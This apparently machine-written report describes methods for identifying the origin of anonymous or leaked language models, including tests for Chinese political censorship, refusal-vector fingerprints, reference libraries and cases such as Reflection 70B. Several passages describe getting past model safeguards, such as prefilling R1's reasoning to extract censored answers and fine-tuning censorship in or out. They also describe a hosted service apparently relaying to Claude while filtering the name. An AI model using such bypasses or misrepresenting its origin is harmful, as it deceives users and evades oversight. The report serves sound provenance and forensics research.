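Matching cutoff dates can lead to a wrong attribution, as happened in March 2026 with an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha. Its self-reported training cutoff was May 2025, the same as the one reported by DeepSeek's chatbot, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. NDTV quoted a Reddit user who took the date as a sign that the model was DeepSeek's next. It was an early test version of a model from Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, according to a company statement carried by DZRH.

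### The Karpathy question

In early November 2026, Claude users tried to tell whether they were talking to an unreleased model by asking, with search and memory turned off, where OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy had gone in 2026. 凤凰网 reported that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok failed, while the suspected new model answered correctly.

The correct answer was Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) dates the announcement to 19 May. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the cutoff for both the model's training data and its reliable knowledge. Fable 5.1 failed on an event from before its stated cutoff, so its failure can't show that it was trained earlier than the suspected new model. A correct answer isn't strong evidence either, since a model could guess Anthropic from a short list of leading laboratories.

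A similar test a month earlier had a better design. 新智元's *Fable 5.5突袭上线！全网首测，真超级智能来了* (2026) describes users asking about "Tibo", the nickname of an OpenAI manager known for resetting customers' usage limits. One developer asked Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's API and a model labelled Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. The model in Claude Code described the right person, while the one accessed through the API described someone else. This suggests that the label covered two different models, but one answer from each isn't enough to establish that, because the same model can answer differently on another try and Claude Code adds its own instructions. Asking 20 such questions several times through both routes would have given a much clearer result.

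Users called the suspected new model Fable 5.5. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2, which may or may not have been the model they tested. They couldn't have worked out which Claude model it was from its knowledge cutoff, because Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 as the cutoff for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

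## Censorship and refusals as signs of national origin

Two models trained in the same months can differ in what they will discuss because their developers work under different laws. China's rules are the best studied. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit output that incites subversion or separatism, or that harms the nation's image. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a service to the public, and must keep illegal content out by screening it and retraining their models. Screening can happen outside the model, but retraining changes the weights, so it can leave traces in leaked files.

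China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, audits how often models respond appropriately to politically sensitive questions. Developers therefore have a reason to train models to give approved answers as well as refusals.

### Building a set of test questions

An analyst needs questions whose answers depend on Chinese rules but not on ordinary safety training. In *R1dacted*, a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) first tried an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83 percent of them, because many were harmful requests that happened to mention China. An analyst using that set would therefore mistake almost any cautious model for a Chinese one.

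They then built their own set, using an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet to help draw up 96 categories of sensitive topics, and collecting questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They dropped every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe and kept only those that R1 censored, which left about 10,030. Because the set contains only questions that R1 censored, it is useful mainly for testing other models. On 2,880 new questions, 30 per category, R1 censored every question in 66 categories.

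The test also needs matched neutral questions. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote each request in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. All the requests concerned lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organizing a petition. A model that is merely cautious should refuse all three versions about equally often.

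The analyst should count refusals separately from answers that repeat official phrasing, omit the key fact or invent a false one. Only 2.7 percent of R1's censored answers were refusals. The other 97.3 percent were ready-made statements favourable to China, which a count of refusals would miss. R1 skipped its usual written reasoning before both kinds of answer, which is another useful sign. As an example of a false answer, Pan and Xu found that a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

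The questions should be in Chinese, English and at least one language with no obvious connection to the subject. China Media Project (2025) describes a SpeechMap.ai test that used Finnish. When Naseh and colleagues translated their questions, R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81.3 percent in Korean and 61.2 percent in Farsi.

### Results for Chinese and American models

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. The Chinese models refused far more often, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. This is evidence that general weakness or caution does not explain the Chinese models' refusals. A version of ChatGLM released before the Interim Measures took effect had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, at 10 percent. Pan and Xu call this suggestive, but note that ChatGLM's academic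 origins might also explain it.

| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, political questions in Chinese (Pan and Xu) | 10–60% | 0–2.8% |
| Refusals in English, request set in China (Liu and colleagues) | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Refusals in English, same request set abroad (Liu and colleagues) | 24.0% | 0.0% |

The difference between the last two rows is more informative than either row alone. Liu and colleagues also compared how often Chinese and American models refused harmful political and non-political requests. The gap between the two groups was 18 percentage points larger for political requests, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.24) and disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. A high overall refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of origin.

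Results from the matched questions still need careful interpretation, because the American models also refused more often when a request concerned China. Suppose an analyst gives a leaked model 40 matched pairs of requests. It refuses both versions of 6, only the Chinese version of 12, only the foreign version of 2 and neither version of 20. Only the 14 pairs with different results help show whether the country matters. If it made no difference, the probability of a split of at least 12 to 2 towards China would be (91 + 14 + 1) / 16,384, or about one in 155, so the model almost certainly treats China differently. But it refused 45 percent of the Chinese versions and 20 percent of the foreign ones, and that gap of 25 points is much closer to the average for the American models (23 points) than for the Chinese ones (62).

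The language of the questions can also hide the difference. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap for the Chinese models fell by 42 points, to about 20. The models more often deflected instead of refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23 percent of their answers to political questions in Chinese and 2 percent in English.

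The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions rather than refusals. In September 2025 it reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as four American models did. The test used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Party talking points in 12 percent of its Chinese answers and 5 percent of its English ones, versus 2 to 3 percent for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

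In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Agreement was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. An analyst who tested Kimi only in English could therefore have missed most of this agreement. These scores can't be compared with the September ones because CAISI had expanded the question set.

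CAISI is not neutral. Its September announcement quoted the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". But its censorship results broadly agree with the academic ones. Its 2026 evaluations of two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, included no censorship results.

### Models from other countries

Russian models show a similar pattern. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models from several countries on questions about political figures. Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused a very high share of questions in Russian. The Chinese models refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others.

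The language in which a model refuses most often doesn't reliably indicate where the model comes from. Mistral's model, which is French, refused most in Arabic, as did Qwen and DeepSeek, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Some apparent refusals were just statements that the model didn't know the politician. Refusals that concentrate on one country's leaders, in that country's language, are better evidence.

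A government's official phrasing can point to the wrong country too. CEPA, a US think tank, describes an audit in which six models answered seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. An analyst who saw only the Russian answers might have taken DeepSeek for a Russian model.

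### Trained censorship and outside filters

A company can also censor a model with separate software that checks questions and answers. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes DeepSeek's online service deleting its own answers. That suggests an outside filter, since a model cannot remove text the user has already seen. A user who ran DeepSeek locally found that it still repeated propaganda, so that behavior was in the weights.

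Leaked files normally contain the weights without the hosting platform's filter, so the best figures for comparison come from models that researchers ran themselves. According to Ticong, CAISI ran DeepSeek's models itself. Pan and Xu sent their questions through online interfaces, and Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the platform as refusals. Both studies' refusal rates for Chinese models may therefore be higher than an analyst would find with the weights alone.

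A model can also fail to answer because its training data didn't cover the subject. To rule this out, an analyst can try to get the answer another way. If the answer appears, the model had the knowledge and something in its training suppressed it. Naseh and colleagues started R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary, and R1 then fully answered 97.9 percent of the questions it had censored. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that two other methods, having the model continue a text and showing it a few examples first, worked well on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax.

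### Refusal vectors

An analyst with the weights can also examine how a model represents requests that it should refuse. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, calculate a *refusal vector* for this purpose:

1. Run about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through the model, and record the list of numbers that each layer produces at the last token.
2. For each layer, average the lists for the harmful prompts to get h, and those for the harmless prompts to get s.
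3. Calculate the direction from one average to the other, r = (h − s) / ‖h − s‖.
4. Average r over the middle 90 percent of the layers and rescale the result to length 1.

If a layer had only two numbers, with h = (0.9, 0.5) and s = (0.3, −0.3), then h − s would be (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. The analyst compares two models by the cosine similarity of their final vectors.

| Model compared | Similarity |
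|---|---|
| Quantized version of the base | 0.97–0.99 |
| Base with an adapter (a small set of added weights) | 0.80–0.96 |
| Fine-tuned version | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merge with another model | 0.67–0.79 |
| Version with its refusals deliberately weakened | 0.47–0.50 |
| Independently trained model | −0.02 to 0.03 |

Xu and Sheng correctly matched all 76 derivatives to six base families using compressed versions of these vectors. But several of the base models have different hidden sizes, so an analyst could have told them apart from their configuration files. The low scores for independent models are better evidence that the method works.

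Those low scores also show that the vector indicates a model's lineage, not its national origin. Three Chinese models, Qwen2.5, Baichuan2 and InternLM2, scored between −0.004 and 0.020 against each other. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 scored 0.007, although Meta made both. Two models can therefore refuse the same requests and still have unrelated refusal vectors.

DeepSeek's distilled Llama model scored 0.53 to 0.63 against four other derivatives of the same Llama model. Xu and Sheng attribute the lower scores to distillation, which they say doesn't preserve the original weights. But this model is a fine-tuned Llama, so some similarity should remain. Unlike HuRef, the method would fail if someone disguised a model by reordering its embedding columns.

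### How the inference can fail

A Western company can inherit censorship by building on a Chinese base model. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who did this struggled to remove the official Chinese framing.

Further training can remove this censorship, however. The American company Perplexity made R1 1776 by training DeepSeek-R1 on 40,000 prompts in several languages, covering about 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 their 10,030 questions and found no censored answers. Political questions would no longer connect the model to DeepSeek, but comparing its weights with R1's still should.

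Censorship can also disappear without anyone trying to remove it. DeepSeek's six distilled models, four based on Qwen and two on Llama, censored only 0.15 to 0.30 percent of the same questions. A Chinese company did the last training on all six, and another trained the base models for four of them, so an analyst relying on this test would not have identified any of them as Chinese. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, censored 13.4 percent. Naseh and colleagues chose the questions because R1 censored them, so other questions might reveal more censorship.

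A model can pick up censorship from its training data. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a classifier to recognize sanitized Chinese text and found evidence of bias in every model it evaluated. Fortune (2026) reported on research into Chinese propaganda in CulturaX, an open training dataset. The evidence suggested that China's information controls may affect American models, but not that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the models.

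A model can learn to censor from very little data. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary distillation examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Qwen is itself Chinese, which may have made this easier. Even so, a developer who distils a censored model could copy its censorship unintentionally, and a forger could add censorship to disguise a model's origin.

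### The base model, the last trainer and the state

If a leaked model still gives official Chinese answers in several languages when run offline, it was probably trained to meet Chinese rules, or it descends from or imitates a model that was. Comparing its weights with those of public models can narrow this down. If the model matches Qwen and censors about as much as Qwen does, the base model explains the censorship and the last trainer could be anywhere. If it censors much more than its base, the later training probably added the extra censorship. That makes a developer serving the Chinese market more likely, although distillation from a censored model could have the same effect. If the weights match no public model, strong censorship is moderate evidence of a Chinese developer, but it doesn't show which one.

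The absence of censorship is weaker evidence of national origin than its presence. A developer may add political training late, so an early checkpoint could lack it. Numbat, the alleged Anthropic leak, supposedly had no conversational training, so it would probably refuse few requests no matter who made it.

Even a clear pattern of Chinese censorship is very weak evidence that the state directed the work. China's security assessment applies to companies offering services to the public, and 238 generative AI services completed the required filing in 2024. A private start-up's model could therefore show the same censorship as a state laboratory's. A laboratory building a model only for internal use would have less reason to add it.

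## Reference libraries and the risk of a false match

An analyst can compare weights, outputs or refusals only with those of known models. A *reference library* is a collection of such models, or of measurements taken from them, kept for this purpose. Public libraries cover models that developers have released or offer online. The most serious leaks are likely to involve unreleased models, which no public library contains. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that companies and research laboratories hold many more models privately than public repositories contain.

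### Best match or no match

A search always returns a closest entry, even if the right one is missing. Numbat's files would have a nearest neighbour in any library, whether they hold Anthropic's model or random numbers. Choosing the best match from a fixed list is *closed-set* identification. *Open-set* identification is harder because the analyst must also be able to conclude that nothing in the library matches.

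*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identifies the language model behind an application by sending it eight prompts. The researchers chose prompts that different models answer differently but that each model answers consistently. "Who created you?" works well even though many models give a false answer, because a consistent false answer is still distinctive. In the open-set version, a small neural network turns the eight answers into a list of 384 numbers, and the tool finds the most similar list in its database. Users can add a model to the database without retraining the network.

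| Task, with 42 model versions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choose from a fixed list | 95% |
| Find the closest database entry | 91% |
| The same, for a model added after the network was trained | 81% |
| Recognize that a model has no entry | 82% |

Pasquini and colleagues treat a missing entry as a special case that lasts only briefly after a model's release, but for leaks it is closer to the normal case. Suppose 100 leaked models turn up and only 10 are in the library. If the last test is right 82 percent of the time, whether or not a model is in the library, it will correctly report a match for about 8 of the 10 and wrongly report one for about 16 of the other 90. About two thirds of the reported matches would then be false.

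A close relative can also hide that the right entry is missing. In the TokenPrint experiments, Wu and colleagues tested five distilled models, each time removing the true base model from the candidates. Another model from the base's developer ranked first all five times. When they also removed the closest relatives, the top candidate usually beat the second by less than 1 percent. A narrow lead may therefore mean that the library lacks the true base model, but they warn that a rule for declaring "no match" would need its own validation data.

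*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* tests all the candidates together. For each prompt, it measures how far the unknown model's response is from each candidate's. It then shuffles these distances among the candidates 1,000 times to see how often chance would make one candidate stand out as much as the closest one does. If that is rare, it adds the closest candidate to the answer set and repeats the test with the rest. If no candidate stands out in the first round, the set is empty.

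With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, this method found both in 96 percent of cases, and its answer sets averaged 2.1 models. Methods that tested candidates one at a time made more false matches as the number of candidates grew. But a candidate can stand out without being an ancestor, for example because it was trained on similar data. An empty answer set means only that no candidate on the list stood out. The models tested had at most 3 billion weights, and the main experiments used 100,000 prompts, which could be expensive to run on a commercial service.

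### What the existing libraries contain

Hugging Face is the largest source of known models, and uploaders can declare which model theirs came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used these declarations to arrange a collection of 1.86 million models into family trees. The trees have large gaps, since fewer than 30 percent of models had a declared parent when Horwitz and colleagues examined the site. Their Model Atlas, which maps models as points and derivations as arrows, showed about 63,000 models.

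One proposal is to infer undeclared parent models from the weights. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order of hidden units, so within one family the models with the closest weights are probably parent and child or siblings. Upload dates and signs of quantization help determine which model is the parent. An analyst who uses a map of these relationships should check whether each link was declared or guessed, and declared links can also be false.

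Other libraries store measurements instead of models. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers 305 models from 153 organizations. The researchers gave each model 600 prompts and used a separate model to turn every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They joined each model's lists and shortened the result with a fixed random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between models. The method needs only the models' answers, so it also works on online services, and adding a model doesn't change the existing entries.

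They tested it on 83 pairs that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs, holding back a fifth of the pairs for each test. Given one related and one unrelated pair, the best version ranked them correctly 99 percent of the time. When asked for a yes or no answer, it found 98 percent of related pairs, and about 90 percent of the matches it reported were correct. Since the test had equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs, it must have wrongly matched about one unrelated pair in ten. At that rate, a search of all 305 entries would produce about 30 false matches. The true number may be lower, because some of the random pairs may have been related without being listed as such.

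Two companies, Cisco and VAIL, also had catalogues of model measurements in 2026. Cisco released its Model Provenance Kit with measurements of about 150 base models from 20 publishers, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). By August, Cisco's catalogue had 184 models and VAIL's had 1,159. Cisco's kit compares weights, while VAIL's method compares the scores that models give to possible next tokens. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) used both the kit and VAIL's method to study NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Alibaba's Qwen.

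For the 22 Nemotron models in Cisco's catalogue with documented Qwen ancestry, Qwen models made up 20.9 percent of the 15 nearest neighbours and 12.0 percent of the whole catalogue. For 27 such models in VAIL's catalogue, Qwen models made up 28.1 percent of the 100 nearest neighbours and 14.9 percent of the whole catalogue. These figures show a clear tendency across each group, but not how often either catalogue would identify the right parent of a single model. Both catalogues consist mainly of models with public weights, and the percentages depend on which models the companies chose to include.

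Cisco says the first stage of its kit can classify two models as related because their architecture specifications are identical, without reading the weights. An analyst should avoid this shortcut because anyone can copy a specification. The score based only on weights is safer.

Exact copies are much easier to find. SHA-Index, a community project, collects the SHA-256 hashes of weight files on Hugging Face from the small pointer files that Git stores. It can identify a renamed copy without downloading the weights, but it can't identify a converted or fine-tuned one.

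### The arithmetic of searching

A false-match rate that is acceptable for one comparison may be far too high for a search. If each comparison with an unrelated model has probability p of a false match, and the n comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a false-match rate of 0.1 percent per entry, the chance of at least one false match in a library of 1,000 entries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The table applies the same calculation to libraries of the sizes described above. The 0.1 percent rate is an assumption and was not measured for any of them.

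| Entries | Chance of a false match at 0.1% per comparison | Rate per comparison needed to keep the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (LLMmap) | 4% | 1 in 4,200 |
| 184 (Cisco) | 17% | 1 in 18,000 |
| 305 (LLM DNA) | 26% | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 99,500 |
| 1,159 (VAIL) | 69% | 1 in 115,000 |

To lower the false-match rate, the analyst must require a higher similarity score. Suppose the scores of unrelated models are normally distributed with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A cutoff of 0.355 gives a false-match rate of 0.1 percent, while a rate of 1 in 99,500 requires a cutoff of about 0.413. A heavily retrained derivative that scores 0.39 would pass the first cutoff and fail the second. Because a larger library requires a higher cutoff, it makes weak relationships harder to detect.

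Few methods have been tested well enough to support such low rates. Cisco tested its kit on 111 pairs, of which 56 were unrelated. All four errors involved heavily altered relatives, so the kit apparently made no false matches. But with 56 unrelated pairs, the true false-match rate could be as high as 5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 unrelated pairs without an error, and showing that it is below 1 in 99,500 would take about 300,000. *Stemma* (2026), another method for comparing outputs, reports its results at a false-match rate of 1 percent because a false accusation can do legal and reputational harm. That rate may be low enough for testing one named suspect, but a search of 1,000 entries would produce ten false matches on average.

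Searching many reference models for a match weakens the strongest weight comparisons much less than it weakens most output tests, which produce far weaker evidence to begin with. Zhu and colleagues' p-value for Miqu and Llama 2 was so small that multiplying it by 1,000 to correct for a search of 1,000 models would make no practical difference.

### Why related entries change the calculation

The formula assumes independent comparisons, but libraries contain many versions of the same models. Suppose the 1,000 entries are 50 families of 20 nearly identical models. A model that falsely matches one member of a family will usually match all 20. The chance of any false match falls to about 5 percent, because there are effectively only 50 comparisons. The average number of false matches per search is still one, but they usually come in groups of 20. Twenty matches from one family can therefore look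 like overwhelming evidence, even though they are closer to a single piece of evidence.

The false-match rate also depends on the unknown model. A small English model from 2023 may resemble almost nothing in a library of recent Chinese models, while a new Chinese model may resemble dozens of them because they share training data. A rate measured on random pairs would be too low for the new Chinese model. To address this, *Stemma* includes in its test set three groups of Qwen-based models with similar architectures and training but separate origins.

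A search in stages reduces both problems. The analyst first looks for the closest families, counting each family once, and then compares the unknown model with a few members of each. The second stage should use different evidence from the first. If a search by outputs leaves five candidates, and a weight test has a false-match rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of a false match among the five is about 0.5 percent. This holds only if whatever caused false matches in the first test doesn't also cause them in the second. Shared training data, for example, can cause false matches in an output test, even one repeated with new prompts, but not normally in a weight test.

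If other evidence has already pointed to one suspect, the analyst makes a single comparison and doesn't need to correct for searching. The correction is still needed if the suspect was chosen because it came top in a search, even if the final report mentions only that one comparison.

### What an entry should contain

An entry needs enough detail for someone to repeat the measurements years later, when the model may no longer be available.

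| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, exact version, release date, date of measurement and file hashes |
| Tokenizer | Vocabulary, merge list, special tokens and chat template; for online services, token counts for fixed strings |
| Weight statistics | Measurements for each layer, with the program and version that produced them |
| Answers to fixed probes | Full text and any token probabilities, with the prompts, settings and system message |
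| Knowledge cutoff | The stated date, and monthly scores on dated questions |
| Known derivatives | Parents and children, with the evidence for each link |

Storing each model's full answers alongside its LLM DNA entry is worth the space. Two entries are comparable only if they were computed with the same prompts, the same model for representing meaning and the same random projection. An analyst who has the full answers could recompute all the entries with a better method. This matters most for online models, because once a developer withdraws one, nobody outside the company can send it new prompts.

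A reference library can store measurements of a model's weights without storing the weights themselves. Cisco's dataset page on Hugging Face describes a table for each model, in which every row gives a measurement's name, position and value. The page warns users not to treat similarity scores as legal proof of lineage, and notes that new or rare architectures may match no family until someone updates the catalogue.

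Each size of a model needs its own entry in the reference library. Chen and colleagues found that AWM, which compares weights, scores different sizes from the same series about as low as unrelated models. A library with only the smallest version could therefore miss a leak of the largest.

The entry should also give the reason for each family label, since one wrong label can spread to every later match. Cisco's rules, as Chang and colleagues describe them, require official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the checkpoint, or an authoritative analysis by a third party. A similar name or a high similarity score isn't enough.

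### Depositing a fingerprint without the weights

Developers could fill the largest gap in the libraries by depositing measurements of unreleased models. *SELF* (2025) describes one suitable measurement, a fingerprint that a model's owner calculates from the weights after training and later compares with a suspected copy. A trusted organization could hold such fingerprints and check leaked files against them without developers having to share their weights.

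A developer unwilling to share even the fingerprint could publish a *cryptographic commitment*, which fixes the contents of a file without revealing them:

1. The developer calculates a fingerprint, such as HuRef's invariant terms, and saves it in a file with the model's version and the exact method.
2. It adds a long random number to the file, calculates the SHA-256 hash and publishes only the hash in a dated public log.
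3. If a suspected leak appears, the developer releases the file. Anyone can check its hash against the log, calculate the same fingerprint from the leaked weights and compare the two.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the file's contents and checking their guesses against the hash. The developer should commit to a fingerprint rather than the hash of the weights, because only a fingerprint would still roughly match a quantized copy.

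A close match would prove that the developer had the fingerprint by the date in the log. If that date was before the weights appeared anywhere else, the match would be strong evidence that the developer had the model too. It wouldn't show who leaked the model or whether the developer had trained it from scratch. If Anthropic had made such a commitment before numbat appeared, it could have released the file and let outsiders check any match. A mismatch would have been less conclusive, because numbat could have been a different Anthropic model.

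Developers have reason to object to sharing a readable fingerprint, which may reveal the number of layers, or answers to fixed probes, which would show how capable an unreleased model is. A commitment hides this information until the developer opens it, but nobody can use the commitment without the developer's cooperation, and a company embarrassed by a leak may prefer to say nothing.

How often a company would need to make a new deposit depends on the fingerprint. If it relied on file hashes, it would need one for every checkpoint. If it used measurements that survive further training, one deposit could cover many checkpoints, although a new training run from random weights would need another. The company would also have to keep the unopened files and their random numbers safe for years.

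A readable deposit could also help a forger by showing which numbers to imitate. Simple statistics are the easiest to imitate. In many models, a forger can give a matrix a chosen standard deviation by rescaling it and adjusting another matrix to compensate. More detailed fingerprints should be harder to imitate, but a deposit scheme would need to be tested against people trying to forge them. Xu and Sheng propose a cryptographic framework that might extend their refusal vectors to models whose weights are secret, but they tested the vectors, not a working deposit system.

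The hardest problem is that a hash doesn't show where the fingerprint came from. A developer could deposit invented numbers so that a later leak wouldn't match, or measurements of another company's public model so that it could claim that model's derivatives. Comparing each deposit with public models would catch the copied measurements if the deposit is readable. To catch invented numbers, an independent examiner would have to calculate the fingerprint on the developer's own computers and confirm that the weights there belonged to the model named in the deposit.

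## How outsiders identified anonymous and mislabelled models

Without deposited fingerprints, outsiders have had to identify unknown models from whatever they could download or query. Most public cases involve *stealth models*, which developers offer under a code name to get feedback before launch. The developers usually identify themselves within weeks, so anyone can check the guesses.

### gpt2-chatbot, April–May 2024

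In late April 2024, a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The model was about as good as GPT-4, so hardly anyone believed it was GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019.

By 29 April, users had collected two main clues to the model's developer. Its replies repeatedly identified it as an OpenAI model based on GPT-4. It also mishandled certain strings that are special tokens in OpenAI's tokenizer, while other companies' models processed them as ordinary text.

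The tokenizer was better evidence than the model's description of itself, but OpenAI had published that tokenizer and anyone could have reused it. When the model described itself, it may simply have been repeating its hidden instructions. The programmer Simon Willison published what appeared to be those instructions, which included a statement that the model was ChatGPT, from OpenAI.

Then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that he had a soft spot for gpt2. He could have been hinting at an OpenAI test or just enjoying the rumour. The site withdrew the model on 30 April. A week later two more appeared, im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot and im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot. Altman had posted the first name shortly before users found it on the site, which was much stronger evidence that OpenAI had made the models, because an outsider would have had no way of knowing the name.

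OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May. William Fedus, who worked there, wrote that the company had been testing a version of it as im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot. This confirmed that OpenAI was the developer, though Fedus named only one of the three models. People who had guessed GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 had correctly identified the company but not the product.

### Reflection 70B, September 2024

Reflection 70B had a named developer from the start, but there was a dispute over what the model really was. On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the AI writing company HyperWrite, announced it as the best open model in the world. He said it was a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, made with training data from the company Glaive.

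Over the next two days, people who downloaded the weights failed to reproduce the announced scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, found that the model scored below the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. A Reddit user then subtracted the published weights from those of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The published weights were much closer to those of Llama 3, the older model, and the differences looked like those an adapter would leave.

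Shumer blamed a faulty upload, posted new files and offered a hosted version in the meantime. The hosted version did better in tests, which raised the question of whether it was the same model.

On 8 September, users reported signs that the hosted version was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The word "Claude" seemed to vanish from its answers, as if a filter were deleting it. Users also asked it to repeat unusual strings with answers limited to a few tokens. The tokenizer determines where such an answer breaks off. In the toy byte-pair encoding example above, one tokenizer splits "then" into "the" and "n" and the other into "t" and "hen", so a one-token limit would cut the answer to "the" with the first and "t" with the second. The hosted version's answers broke off at the same points as Claude's.

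The tokenizer test was a good one because it distinguishes a service that passes requests on to Claude from a model distilled from Claude. A Llama model trained on Claude's answers might well identify itself as Claude, but it would still split text with Llama's tokenizer. However, the results were poorly recorded, and most of the evidence survives as screenshots. Nobody could repeat the test because, according to users, the service soon began to behave like an OpenAI model and later like Llama.

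Shumer apologised on 10 September for announcing the model too early. In October, Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published a longer account, in which he said that a bug in the evaluation code had inflated some of the scores and denied having used Claude's service or filtered any words. The comparison of weights resolved the question about the first set of files, and anyone with a copy can repeat it. Which model ran behind the hosted version remains disputed.

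### Ox Alpha, 20–26 August 2026

On 20 August, Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and on OpenCode, a coding tool. It was free, accepted text, images and video, and could take in just over a million tokens at once. OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha*, attributed the model to a third party that chose to remain anonymous and described OpenRouter as only passing requests along.

On 21–22 August, the guesses included Xiaomi, Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), the Beijing company that makes the GLM models. The case for Google rested largely on vague posts by its employees. According to *Ox Alpha is GLM*, an analysis by the marketing firm DEJAN, these posts made many people expect a new Gemini. Altman's hints had been fairly reliable in 2024, but the Google employees' posts did not help identify the developer.

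The first substantial evidence came from token counts. According to King of Computer Media's *Anonymous model “牛來” Ox Alpha appears on OpenRouter* (2026), a researcher called dax sent 25 different sets of prompts to Ox Alpha and to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Ox Alpha's count was always exactly 75 tokens higher, presumably because of hidden instructions.

A later comparison used 50 strings. Tabbit's *Jonathan Turner* (2026), a browser company's summary of a post compiling other people's measurements, reports that GLM-5.3 matched Ox Alpha on all 50, Xiaomi's MiMo on 18, Gemini on 11, and DeepSeek and Kimi on 9 each. Tabbit labels these figures unverified. If they are right, a tokenizer as different as MiMo's would match on 25 independent strings about once in 120 billion tries (0.36²⁵). Real test strings are never fully independent, but coincidence is still not a serious explanation. A serious possibility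 was that another developer had used GLM's public tokenizer.

Dax also compared token counts for four short videos, and Ox Alpha's were identical to those of GLM-5V-Turbo, Z.ai's model for images and video. Tabbit lists them as 296, 296, 884 and 1,064. The count depends on how many frames the software samples, how it resizes them and how many tokens it uses per second of video (about 147 here). Developers make these choices separately, so agreement on all of them is informative, although four videos with three different counts is a small sample.

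King of Computer Media also ruled out Xiaomi because Ox Alpha did not accept audio, while MiMo v2.5 does. That evidence is too weak to exclude the company, which could have been testing a model without audio or could have left audio switched off.

Another researcher, Robert Lukoszko, analysed the tokenizer and got a different answer. The technology site tbreak reported that his analysis matched Ox Alpha to Microsoft's Phi and MAI models and ruled out the leading Chinese laboratories. The news site Wccftech, which had leaned towards Z.ai, changed its assessment. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by the weekend the AI analyst Andrew Curran found people "less sure of anything" than the night before.

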